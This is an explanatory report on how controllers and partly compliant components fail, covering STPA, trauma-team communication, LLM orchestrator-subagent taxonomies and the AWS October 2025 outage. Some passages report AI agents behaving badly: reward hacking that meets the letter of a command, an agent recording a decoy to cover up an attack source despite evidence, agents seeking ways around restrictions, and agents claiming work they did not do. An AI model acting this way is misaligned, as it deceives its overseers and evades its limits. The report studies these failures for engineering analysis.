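# How partly compliant subsystems fail when their controllers are unreliable

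## Controllers, components and what passes between them

In many systems, one part decides what to do and others do it. A grid operator tells power plants how much electricity to produce, air traffic control tells a flight crew what altitude to hold, and a manager assigns jobs to staff. The part that issues commands is the controller, and the parts that receive them and act are its components. A command may be an order in words, a value for a machine to maintain (a set point), or a small part of a larger goal. Many AI systems now work this way too, with one program splitting up a task and passing the pieces to others.

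Problems arise when the controller is unreliable and the components carry out only some of its commands. The two faults sometimes cancel, because a component that does not carry out a bad command may keep the system from failing, but they can also add up, because a component that skips some commands will probably skip some good ones.

Control engineers draw the arrangement as a loop. In the generic loop in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of finding hazards in a design, the controller has a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. It uses this model to choose commands, and feedback keeps the model up to date. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is descending when it is climbing will probably give a bad command next. Loops also stack, so the same part can be both a component and a controller. An aircraft's automation, for example, takes commands from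 the crew and sends commands to the brakes.

The handbook cautions that a control structure "does not assume obedience". In the diagram, an arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means only that the design includes a way of sending instructions. The radio may be dead, the instruction may be unsafe, or the pilots may do something else.

### From issue to report

A command passes through five stages. In a restaurant kitchen, the head chef reads a ticket and decides that the fish cook should make two plaice, one without butter (issue). She calls the order across a noisy room (transmission). The cook accepts, queries or ignores it (acceptance). He cooks the fish (execution), then calls back that it is ready, and she decides what to ask for next (report). Each stage can fail separately, but the failures look much alike to the chef. If no fish arrives, she cannot tell whether the cook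 misheard the order, refused it or burnt the fish.

Emergency medicine has a drill for this problem, closed-loop communication, which came from military and aviation practice. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a study of veterinary resuscitation training, describes three steps: the sender asks a named person for an action, that person acknowledges the request aloud, and the sender confirms having heard the reply. In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024) coded video of four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish hospital. They extended the loop to as many as five messages to include confirmations made after the task was finished, which they thought mattered as much as confirming the order. They also counted a reply as a read-back only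 if the receiver repeated some of the content. That seems right, because a bare "yes" shows only that the receiver heard something.

In one exchange in their transcripts, a documenting nurse tells an assistant nurse to start from the top, and the assistant nurse answers, "I can't, I cannot reach it." The assistant nurse understood the order but could not carry it out, and the controller found out at once. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, a study of nursing and medical students in mock emergencies, describes less orderly scenes, with leaders who did not make clear who was to act, incomplete drug orders shouted into the room, and nursing students who gave no confirmation.

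People weigh up an instruction before accepting it, a stage that a simple machine such as a valve lacks. Chester Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) based a theory of authority on this. According to Newport's *Authority Revisited*, the theory holds that authority comes from the subordinates who accept it, and that they accept an order only if, among other conditions, they understand it and see it as consistent with the organisation's purposes.

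Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow a related idea from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a receiver carries out without thinking them over. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI models, and that the models carry out a request if it breaks no hard rule. They also borrow the "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or skill can keep a junior person from voicing a concern. They suggest that an AI model's trained tendency to agree and follow instructions might have a similar effect, but they report no experiment of their own on this.

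### Orchestrators and subagents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM agent as such a model combined with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry out a task in steps. In one common layout, a central agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts, assigns them to other agents, called subagents, and merges their results. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support this layout.

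*AdaptOrch* (2026), a paper on choosing between such layouts, describes a lead agent that decomposes, assigns, monitors and reconciles, and a subagent that receives, executes and reports. The subagent has no step for accepting or refusing, which fits what Tomašev and colleagues describe as a wide zone of indifference.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a worked example. When a user asks a question, the lead agent makes a plan, saves it, and creates several subagents that search the web in parallel. Each command to a subagent should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent sent much less detail, for instance "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two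 others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. All three followed the command on some reading of it, so the failure occurred when the lead agent issued the command.

Text rarely gets garbled in transmission in such a system, but context tends to get lost. Reid and colleagues point out that the delegates generally cannot see the full task, which leaves a subagent with little to check a command against. In the design that *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, context is also lost on the way back, because the orchestrator gets the subagent's result without the reasoning that led to it. This keeps the orchestrator's working text short, which is much of the reason for having subagents, but it also means the orchestrator may be unable to tell a lucky guess from a careful search.

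Anthropic also describes a timing problem. Its lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so it could not steer them midway, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. The post covers the company's own product and mid-2025 models, so it is good evidence that these problems occur but not of how often they occur now.

### Four ways for a controller to be unreliable

A command can be missing, late, wrong or inconsistent with other commands.

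When a needed command never comes, a component may hold the last setting, stop, or use its own judgement. Whatever it does is its fallback action. Ding and colleagues measured how often AI orchestrators fail to delegate when they should. They labelled 166 office-style tasks by whether the main agent ought to delegate, then ran eight models on them in a common test set-up. Of the 89 tasks that called for delegation, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to delegate in 7.8%, Claude-Sonnet-5 in 39.3% and MiniMax-M3 in 79.7%. Some models also made the opposite error of delegating unnecessarily. GPT-5.6-Sol called in subagents on 93.5% of the 77 tasks that the main agent could have handled efficiently alone, compared with 29.8% for Claude-Sonnet-5. The models were scored against the annotators' plan, which favoured parallel work, so part of the gap may be a difference of opinion about how to organise the job. A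 failure to delegate also doesn't necessarily leave the work undone, because the main agent can still do it itself.

A late command is one that would have been correct earlier. During a take-off run, the crew should continue into the air once the aircraft has passed a speed called V1. The *STPA Handbook* lists braking after that point as a hazard, though braking a few seconds earlier could have been the correct way to abandon the take-off.

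A wrong command does harm or wastes effort even if the component carries it out correctly and on time. The controller may issue it because it misunderstands the situation, as with the climbing aircraft, or because it follows a bad decision rule. Anthropic describes early lead agents that sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. The facts of the query were clear, but the agents misjudged how much effort it deserved.

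Inconsistency can be detected only by comparing commands. A controller may respond to the same situation differently on different days. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging tool built around this trait in LLM agents. Because the models generate text partly by chance, an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical input. Inconsistency can also arise between two controllers, when each sends a sensible command but the component cannot satisfy both.

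These kinds overlap somewhat, since a late command is a missing one until it arrives. Published taxonomies also divide them differently. For instance, the four types of unsafe control action in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a command that stops too soon or goes on too long.

### Five ways to comply in part

Partial compliance takes several forms. In one, some components comply and others don't. If an aircraft's brakes respond on one side but fail on the other, the aircraft slows unevenly and may swing towards other objects, which can be worse than not braking at all. In another, a single component follows some commands and drops others, like a cook who makes every dish on the ticket except the one he dislikes.

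A component can also carry out a command only partly, so that the aircraft slows, but not enough. It can also comply late, so that the brakes come on after they were needed even though the controller commanded them in time. The result is the same as with a late command, but the remedy is in a different part of the loop.

The fifth form is following the letter of a command but defeating its purpose. A cook told to have the plates out within ten minutes sends out raw fish after nine minutes. AI researchers call the machine version specification gaming or reward hacking. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as exploiting loopholes in a stated reward to score well while defeating the designers' intent. A log that records only whether the component met the stated terms would show full obedience.

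None of these forms implies a motive. The assistant nurse who could not reach, for example, was not refusing. An override occurs when a component decides to act against a command it has received, and it is useful only if the component has some way of telling right commands from wrong ones. Selective compliance means following right commands more often than wrong ones, whatever the overall rate of compliance.

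### A small model of one component

A few lines of arithmetic can show how much this selectivity matters. The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

A command is right with probability r. The component obeys a right command with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. When it does not obey, it acts on its own judgement, which is right with probability q whatever the command was. The chance S of a good outcome is then

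S = r[a + (1−a)q] + (1−r)(1−b)q

The first term covers right commands, where the component succeeds if it obeys, or if it disobeys but happens to choose a right action. The second term covers wrong commands, where the component succeeds only if it disobeys and then chooses well. The table sets q at 0.6, so that the component's own judgement is mediocre, and compares a good controller with one that is right half the time.

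| How the component responds | S when r = 0.9 | S when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every command (a = b = 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Obeys a random 80% of commands (a = b = 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Complies selectively (a = 0.95, b = 0.3) | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Ignores every command (a = b = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the component obeys a share c of commands regardless of their quality, the formula simplifies to S = cr + (1−c)q, a weighted average of the controller's reliability, r, and the component's own, q. Ignoring commands at random therefore lowers S under the good controller, whose reliability of 0.9 exceeds the component's 0.6, and raises it slightly under the bad one.

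Selective compliance can do better than either full obedience or the component's own judgement. Compared with full obedience, the component gains (1−r)(1−b)q from wrong commands that it refuses and corrects, and loses r(1−a)(1−q) from right commands that it refuses and then gets wrong. With r = 0.9, the gain is 0.042 and the loss is 0.018. To do better than full obedience at this reliability, the component must refuse wrong commands at more than six times the rate at which it refuses right ones. The required ratio rises as the controller improves. At r = 0.5 it is only two-thirds, so even random refusal beats full obedience.

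The selective component in the table obeys more often than the random one, 88.5% of the time when r = 0.9, which gives it a slight advantage in the comparison. But if all components obey 88.5% of commands, the selective component still gives 0.92, while random refusals give about 0.87 and refusals of only right commands give about 0.85. The effect of partial compliance therefore depends on which commands the component drops, and can't be determined from the compliance rate alone.

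Real components may not be able to be this selective. A subagent that sees only part of a task may have no way to tell a wrong command from a right one, and Reid and colleagues say that LLM agents typically accept flawed input from other agents uncritically, which would put b close to 1. Holding q fixed is also optimistic, since a situation confusing enough to mislead the controller will often mislead the component too.

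The formula leaves out coordination, feedback and the spread of failures. S scores one component alone, but a sensible independent action can still clash with what neighbouring components are doing under orders. A real controller may detect the disobedience and correct its next command, or miss it and plan as if the component had obeyed, and in both cases r changes as the work goes on. Failures can also spread, because one component's bad output is often the next one's input.

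## How these failures are classified

Repairing a failure requires first deciding what kind it was. Safety engineers and computer scientists have classified failures for decades, and since 2025 researchers have built new schemes from records of LLM agents at work. The schemes differ mainly in where they place the start of a failure, which determines whether an engineer will try to fix the controller, the component or the link between them.

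### Two engineering schemes and one reactor

The *STPA Handbook* teaches Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method from the idea that accidents are control problems and can happen even when no part breaks. An analyst using STPA decides which losses to prevent, draws the control structure, identifies commands that could be unsafe, and then looks for possible causes.

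The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the method to a chemical reactor. Catalyst flows in through one valve and starts a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water flows through another valve. The controller is a computer, and the components it controls are the two valves. The command to open the water valve can go wrong in three ways. The computer may not send it while the catalyst valve is open, may send it too long after opening the catalyst valve, or may stop sending it before the water valve is fully open. The fourth type of unsafe control action is a command that is dangerous in itself, such as opening the catalyst valve while the water is off.

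Each entry in the analysis names the controller, the command, whether the controller gave it, and the context. The context matters most, because closing the water valve is safe when the catalyst is off and dangerous when it is on. A designer can easily turn each entry into a rule, such as that the computer must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open.

The reactor can still overheat after the computer sends the right command at the right time, so the analyst also asks how a component might fail to carry out a safe command. The lecture notes list possible causes such as a valve mechanism that works badly or late, a conflicting command from a second controller, and a disturbance nobody allowed for. Bad sensors and slow feedback matter too, because they give the computer a false process model.

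Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs on separate machines that coordinate by messages, classify faults by how a machine behaves, whatever the cause. In a crash, the machine stops for good. In an omission fault, it skips some messages or actions. In a timing fault, it does the right thing too early or too late. A Byzantine fault can be any behaviour, including sending different answers to different machines. The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of whom are traitors. Each class includes the ones before it. For example, a crash is an omission fault in which the machine skips everything from some moment on.

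On the reactor, a water valve that seizes up has a crash fault, one that misses an occasional command has an omission fault, and one that opens late has a timing fault. A valve that signals "open" while shut has a Byzantine fault, even if the only cause is a corroded sensor. The computer can fail in the same ways. If it sends a wrong command on time, that is also a Byzantine fault.

The ranking reflects how hard a fault is to guard against, not how much harm it does. A crash is among the easiest faults to guard against, but a water valve that seizes shut while catalyst is flowing could destroy the reactor, whereas one that seizes open would leave the cooling on. STPA separates these cases because it records the context. The ranking is more useful for detection, since a simple timer will catch a valve that never responds but not one that promptly sends a false response.

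Both schemes need a specification to judge behaviour against. A valve has a clear one, but a subagent told to "research the semiconductor shortage" barely has one. Most schemes for LLM agents therefore start from records of what went wrong.

### MAST

Later work most often builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, for an early version, expert annotators examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified fourteen failure modes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the method as grounded theory, in which researchers draw their categories from the cases instead of fixing them beforehand, and reports that the taxonomy is based on more than 200 run records from seven frameworks. The dataset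 later grew to more than 1,600 annotated records, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

The fourteen modes fall into three categories:

- **System design:** disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
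- **Task verification:** stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking wrongly.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the three categories account for 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% of failures. For single modes, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists 11.8% for disobeying the task and 1.5% for disobeying the role, a total of 13.3% for disobeyed instructions. That total rises to 22.6% if drifting off the task and ignoring another agent's input also count as disobedience. Repeating steps alone accounts for 15.7%. The paper presents these figures as rates in its own runs, but they may restate Cemri and colleagues' counts, so they are not reliable as a second measurement.

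Papers do not always use MAST's codes to mean the same thing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fits three of its own case studies to MAST. Two fit well. The other, in which agents under pressure to agree settled near a midpoint, matches no single mode. The paper puts it closest to code 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, whereas *Think Locally, Explain Globally* uses code 2.4 for withholding information.

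### Four taxonomies from 2026

The systems on which MAST is based share an orchestrator and a workspace. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have neither. The agents work for different people or organisations (their principals), and each keeps its documents and instructions private. The researchers derived A²-Failures, a set of 20 failure modes, from more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Five modes concern finding and delegating to other agents, five concern keeping records consistent, four concern checking claims, and six concern conduct.

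Several of these modes are clearly controller failures. In a "silent lead" failure, the lead agent never contacts an agent that has material the lead needs. One lead on an antitrust task wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, although an agent it could have asked had the report. In STPA's terms, the controller did not give a command that the task required.

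Shekkizhar and colleagues also matched their failure modes to MAST's. They count five that are the same as a MAST mode, six that are more acute forms of one, two that change a mode's meaning, and seven that have no counterpart. One of the two that change meaning is "instruction over evidence", which they pair with MAST's disobeying the task specification, although in their mode the agent fails by obeying. In a simulated security incident, for example, an agent with private orders to cover up the source of an attack recorded a decoy even after receiving proof of the true source.

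*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. In the standard set-up, the moderator's only job is to pick an answer if the agents can't agree. In some runs, a supervisor asks questions and gives guidance. The paper sorts 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and finds "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 42.9% of them.

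The label is very broad, so it is weaker evidence against controllers than it appears. Of the 1,379 runs that carry it, 856 have the subtype "unstable coordination", which covers groups that drift or flip between answers. A moderator that only picks the final answer is very unlikely to have caused that. The two subtypes that describe a controller's own mistakes (weak oversight and poor final selection) appear in at most 567 runs, or 17.7% of all runs.

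*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in the messages themselves. It draws 29 categories from 31 technical standards and earlier studies, and separates the source of a fault, what the receiving agent sees, and the effect on the work. This separation is useful because these don't match one to one. For example, a fixed network delay showed up as a late message in 58.3% of test runs and as a timeout in 41.7%.

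The faults a receiver can detect include missing, late, repeated, out-of-order, incomplete and altered messages. These categories roughly follow the older ranking, and the detection results also fit it. Among tasks that failed because of a lost request, only 2.3% continued without an immediate failure signal, compared with 76.2% when the message was readable but missing some of its content. Zhou and colleagues left the controller's opening command out of their tests because a fault there can stop the work from starting. They also excluded errors in a model's own reasoning from the taxonomy, so a bad command that arrives intact does not count as a fault.

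*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) is based on complaints instead of run records. The researchers collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 software projects and kept the 944 about multi-agent problems. Orchestration and execution made up 22.0% of these, memory and state 14.7%, agent roles 3.8% and communication 2.6%. Within orchestration, the largest group was 62 reports of agents failing to coordinate or hand over tasks. One user complained that a manager agent did not seem to delegate to anyone.

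### The schemes on the command loop

The table sorts the main failure modes in each scheme by the five stages of a command. The categories of debate failure come from Pitre and colleagues, the message faults from Zhou and colleagues, and the reported issues from Rehman and colleagues. The placement is a judgement, and some modes could fit in two columns.

| Scheme | Issue | Transmission | Acceptance | Execution | Report |
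|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Command missing, unsafe, mistimed, or of the wrong duration | Missing or wrong communication between controllers | Conflicting command from another controller | Mechanism faulty or slow; outside disturbance | Feedback missing, late or inaccurate |
| Crash-to-Byzantine ranking | Controller halts, skips, mistimes or sends anything | Message lost, late or altered | No separate class | Component halts, skips, acts late or does anything | Report missing, late or false |
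| MAST | No mode for a wrong or unclear command | Withholding information; losing history | Disobeying task or role; not asking for clarification; ignoring input | Repeating steps; drifting off task; stopping early | Missing, incomplete or wrong verification |
| A²-Failures | Silent lead; misdirected request; altered scope | None | Instruction over evidence; component wrongly believes it lacks a capability | Searching for a way round a restriction | Claiming work not done; filing before replies arrive; no re-check |
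| Debate failures | Supervisor asks the wrong questions | Poor information sharing | Correction ignored; refusal to revise | Calculation errors; failed repair | Wrong final selection; premature consensus |
| Message faults | Outside the scheme | Missing, late, repeated, incomplete or altered message | Faulty message accepted | Failed delegation; repeated execution | Same message faults on the way back |
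| Reported issues | Wrong agent selected; role assignment error | Context loss; malformed message | No separate type | Wrong order of execution; tool failure | Incomplete response; lost results |

MAST's empty cell matters most here. MAST's modes mostly describe what an agent did with the instructions it had, although the heading "system design" points towards whoever set up the system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes MAST as focused on design-time problems such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles. In Anthropic's semiconductor example, a vague command led two subagents to duplicate each other's work. The closest MAST modes are probably failing to ask for clarification and repeating steps, which both attribute the failure to the subagents, whereas an analyst using STPA would start with the lead agent's command.

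The matching by Shekkizhar and colleagues has the same problem. The nearest MAST mode they could find for a silent lead was failing to ask for clarification. For "scope distortion", in which an agent drops or changes a limit when it delegates or files work, the nearest was disobeying the task specification. Suppose a buyer sets a price limit, the lead agent leaves it out, and a subagent overspends. An annotator who compares the purchase with the buyer's instructions will see disobedience, although the subagent obeyed the only command it received. The annotator can only classify the failure correctly by comparing each agent's actions with the instructions that agent received.

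The same behaviour can also be classified in a way that places less blame on the agent. One user in the open-source study complained that agents kept using the domain example.com instead of the one specified. Rehman and colleagues classified this as context loss, meaning that the system failed to pass the information along. Using MAST, they might well have classified it as disobeying the task specification. The two failures need quite different repairs, and someone would have to check what text the agents received to know which one occurred.

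None of the schemes for LLM agents has a label for useful disobedience. The closest is "instruction over evidence", which treats some obedience as a fault. When a component saves the task by ignoring a wrong command, there is no failure to classify, so a corpus of failed runs will omit the case. Selective compliance can't be estimated from such a corpus, because the estimate requires counts of right and wrong commands and of how often the component followed each.

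### What the percentages count

Ranking the figures above against each other would be a mistake because they have different denominators. The 13.3% for disobedience is a share of labelled failures, the 42.9% for moderators and hierarchies is a share of failed debates that can each have several labels, and the 22.0% for orchestration is a share of a set of reports that also includes feature requests.

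How often these failures occur also depends on the tasks and the models. In the debates, calculation or representation errors appeared in 25.9% of failures on a set of financial questions and in 2.7% of failures elsewhere. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them very small by current standards. Among these, Qwen-14B failed more often than a GPT model on the same general-knowledge test. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested much newer models, but ran each one in agent software known to work well with it. They say they can't fully separate the effects of the model from those of the software, and they claim only to show which failures occur, not how often.

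Annotators add their own variation. Three people labelled each of 200 failed debates, and their labels overlapped by 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the finer ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is decent, but any percentage could still be off by a few points. Rehman and colleagues cite the same report, about a manager agent that passed data in the wrong format, as an example of an orchestration issue in one place and a tool issue in another.

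Selection probably matters even more in that study. The researchers judged 102 of 500 randomly sampled reports (20.4%) to be real multi-agent issues, compared with 4.1% of the full set. A language model filtered the reports first, and its totals in the sample imply that it missed 20 of the 102. In the full study, the researchers manually reviewed only the reports the model had flagged, so any it missed were excluded.

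Some labels are also true almost by definition. Pitre and colleagues found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of failed debates, but nearly any debate that contains an error and ends with the wrong answer fits that label. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Moderator or hierarchy failures occurred in 12.0% of them, compared with 42.5% of failed debates on a matching mix of tasks. The annotation prompts for the two groups differed, which may explain some of that gap.

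Even if the gap is real, it doesn't give a failure rate for systems in use. If half of all debates fail, those two figures imply that a debate with a moderator or hierarchy failure has a 78% chance of ending in a wrong answer. If only 5% fail, the chance drops to 16%, though nothing about the moderators has changed. Calculating a rate for deployed systems requires knowing how many commands controllers issued and how many went well, and none of these studies counts that. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents, including runaway loops and endless retries, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many commands were issued either.

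## When commands are late or never arrive

A component that gets no command still does something. Suppose a driver steers a car over a radio link and the link drops one command. The car can straighten its wheels, keep them at the last angle it received, or run a routine of its own, such as braking gently to a stop. Keeping the last angle is probably about right on a long bend, but it could take the car off the road if the command is lost halfway through a swerve around a pothole.

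### Doing nothing, repeating or falling back

Control engineers call straightening the wheels a zero-input strategy and keeping the last angle a hold-input strategy. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two for systems that lose commands at random. Much earlier work had assumed the zero-input strategy, apparently because it simplified the equations.

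Designers have more options when a component has its own processor. They can put a copy of the controller on it, or have the controller send a list of future commands in each message for the component to follow if later messages fail. Schenato notes that sending a list takes more computing power and bandwidth. The list also goes out of date if something unexpected happens in the meantime.

Commands can arrive late even when the link works, because the controller itself is slow. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) describes two rules for a control program that overruns its deadline. Under "Kill", the computer abandons the late calculation and starts the next one on schedule. Under "Skip-Next", it finishes the late calculation and skips the next one. Kill avoids acting on old data, but if every calculation overruns, the component never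 gets a command. Under either rule, the component still has to apply zero or repeat the last command during the gap.

### How much loss a system can stand

Some systems tolerate any number of lost commands. A room with a failed heater drifts towards the outdoor temperature and stays there. In others, such as a pole balanced on end, small deviations grow by themselves, and if enough commands go missing, no controller can keep the system stable.

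Let x be the deviation from the desired state. Each step multiplies it by a and adds a small random disturbance w, which has mean zero and variance σ². The controller sees x exactly and sends a command that would cancel ax completely. The link loses each command with probability p, independently of the others, and the component does nothing when that happens. The next deviation is then

- w, if the command arrives (probability 1 − p)
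- ax + w, if the link loses it (probability p)

To get the mean squared deviation, square both cases and average them. The cross term 2axw averages to zero because the new disturbance is independent of x. If the mean squared deviation is M now, one step later it is

M′ = p·a²·M + σ²

M settles at σ²/(1 − p·a²) if p·a² is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. For a = 1.2, p must be below 1/1.44, or about 69%, for M to settle. The table sets σ² to 1.

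| Share of commands lost | p·a² | Long-run mean squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 65% | 0.94 | 15.6 |
| 69% | 0.99 | 156 |
| 70% | 1.01 | No limit |

Performance gets much worse well before the limit. Just past the limit, at 70% loss, the system can still look healthy, because three in ten commands arrive and each removes the whole accumulated deviation. The average grows because of long runs of losses, which are so rare that an operator could watch for quite a while without seeing one. The chance that the next 20 commands all fail is only about 0.08%, but such a run multiplies the deviation by 38.

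The pattern of losses matters as well as the rate. A link that repeatedly loses three commands and then delivers one loses 75% of them, which is over the limit. But no deviation grows for more than three steps, or by more than a factor of about 1.7, so the system stays under control. Xu and colleagues describe guarantees of this kind, such as a rule that a control task never misses more than three deadlines in a row. Real links often fail in bursts, which do more damage than the independent losses the formula assumes.

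*Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) presents the general theory, in which both commands and sensor readings can go missing. It extends earlier results on missing readings, including a 2004 paper by Sinopoli and colleagues on Kalman filtering (a standard way of estimating a system's state from noisy data), which the course notes in Murray Wiki's *EECI08* also cover. The theory distinguishes networks that acknowledge each delivered command, as a read-back does for the team leader in the trauma room, from networks that don't. With acknowledgements, commands and readings each have their own limit on how much loss the system can tolerate, and engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. Without them, the two limits depend on each other and the system tolerates less loss, because the controller gets no confirmation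 that its last command took effect and its estimate of the system's state is less certain.

The limit also depends on how many independent inputs the controller has. Suppose a system has two unstable variables, one growing by a factor of 1.2 per step and the other by a factor of 1.5. By Schenato's formulas, the system can tolerate losing 44% of commands if the controller can adjust each variable separately, but only 31% if a single input has to control both.

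Hold can do worse than zero when commands are large one-off corrections. Suppose a = 1.2 and the deviation is 10. The controller sends −12, which brings the deviation to zero. If the next command is lost, the deviation stays at zero if the component does nothing, but moves to −12 if it repeats the last command. A second loss takes it to −26.4. With full corrections, hold tolerates only about 24% loss. A designer who knows that the component will hold can make each correction smaller, and Schenato's analysis shows that hold then reaches the same 69% limit as zero.

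Holding the last command is better when the need is steady. A house in winter needs about the same heat from hour to hour, so it makes no sense to switch the heater off at each lost command. Schenato found that neither strategy is always better, even with one variable. The result depends on the loss rate and on how heavily the designer weighs deviation against control effort. Zero evidently isn't better in general, although a comparison in the 2007 paper seemed to favour it.

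### Watchdogs, leases and static stability

These calculations assume that the component detects at each step whether a command has arrived. Many real components receive commands irregularly, so a gap between commands might mean that the controller has failed or that it has no command to send.

A watchdog timer detects a failed controller by counting down to a deadline, which a working controller keeps resetting. If the count reaches zero, the timer triggers a fallback action, such as closing a valve or restarting the controller's computer. This is reliable only if healthy controllers always reset the timer in time and failed ones never do. A slow but healthy controller can set off a false alarm. A controller whose main program has frozen may still run the small routine that resets the timer, and one that sends wrong commands won't trip the timer as long as it keeps resetting it.

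A shorter deadline causes more false alarms, but if a = 1.2, waiting ten steps lets a deviation grow about sixfold. In *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a design for large groups of LLM agents, each agent periodically pings another. If it gets no answer, it asks several others to try before the group declares the silent agent dead. These extra checks help prevent a fault on one link from causing a false alarm, and an agent that learns of its own removal can announce itself again. The expected time to detect a crash is about 1.6 times the interval between pings.

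A lease is a permission that expires unless the component renews it. If a controller loses contact with a component, it can wait for the lease to expire and then reassign the job without the risk that two components do it at once. This assumes that the controller and the original component measure time at about the same rate, and that the component stops working when its lease expires. The controller must also be able to renew leases as fast as they expire. If it is down for longer than a lease lasts, healthy components lose their permission to work.

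In a statically stable system, components keep working from their last good state when the controller disappears. They hold a whole configuration instead of a single command. This works only if the old state stays good enough until the controller returns, which is less likely in a longer outage because demand changes and machines fail while nobody can add or replace capacity.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

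Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other companies. Starting on the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in its northern Virginia region disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the start of the disruption to a late command.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner decided which addresses to list for DynamoDB, and three independent programs called Enactors copied its plans into DNS. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in force.

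One Enactor ran into unusual delays. While it retried its updates, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because the check it had made at the start was out of date. At about the same time, the second Enactor deleted plans much older than its own, including the one the slow Enactor had just applied. The deletion emptied DynamoDB's entry in the address book and left the records in a state no Enactor could repair. Connections began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.

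EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when DynamoDB did. Its manager program holds a lease on each physical server and checks in with the server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out over the two and a half hours of the outage. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, which is the purpose of static stability. But the manager did not place new machines on servers without a lease, so customers who requested one got errors, including "insufficient capacity", even though the physical servers were there.

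When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before the manager could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. This cycle can continue indefinitely. Suppose a manager can process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. An attempt that joins a queue of 2,000 will wait 20 minutes, so it will have expired 15 minutes before its turn. The manager works at full speed on attempts that have already failed, and the retries keep the queue long. AWS calls this state congestive collapse.

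AWS had no established procedure for recovering. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of the manager's host machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault was fixed.

The delay had left a backlog in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network, so some machines started without working connections. This caused false alarms from the health checks, a kind of watchdog, on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. The false alarms repeatedly caused healthy equipment to be removed from service and put back. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off the automatic response to failed checks, which returned the healthy equipment to service. EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after DynamoDB's addresses were restored.

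Static stability also failed when credentials expired during the outage on some machines in Redshift, a data-analysis service. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 couldn't supply new ones. The affected clusters stayed unavailable until operators restored them, finishing the next day.

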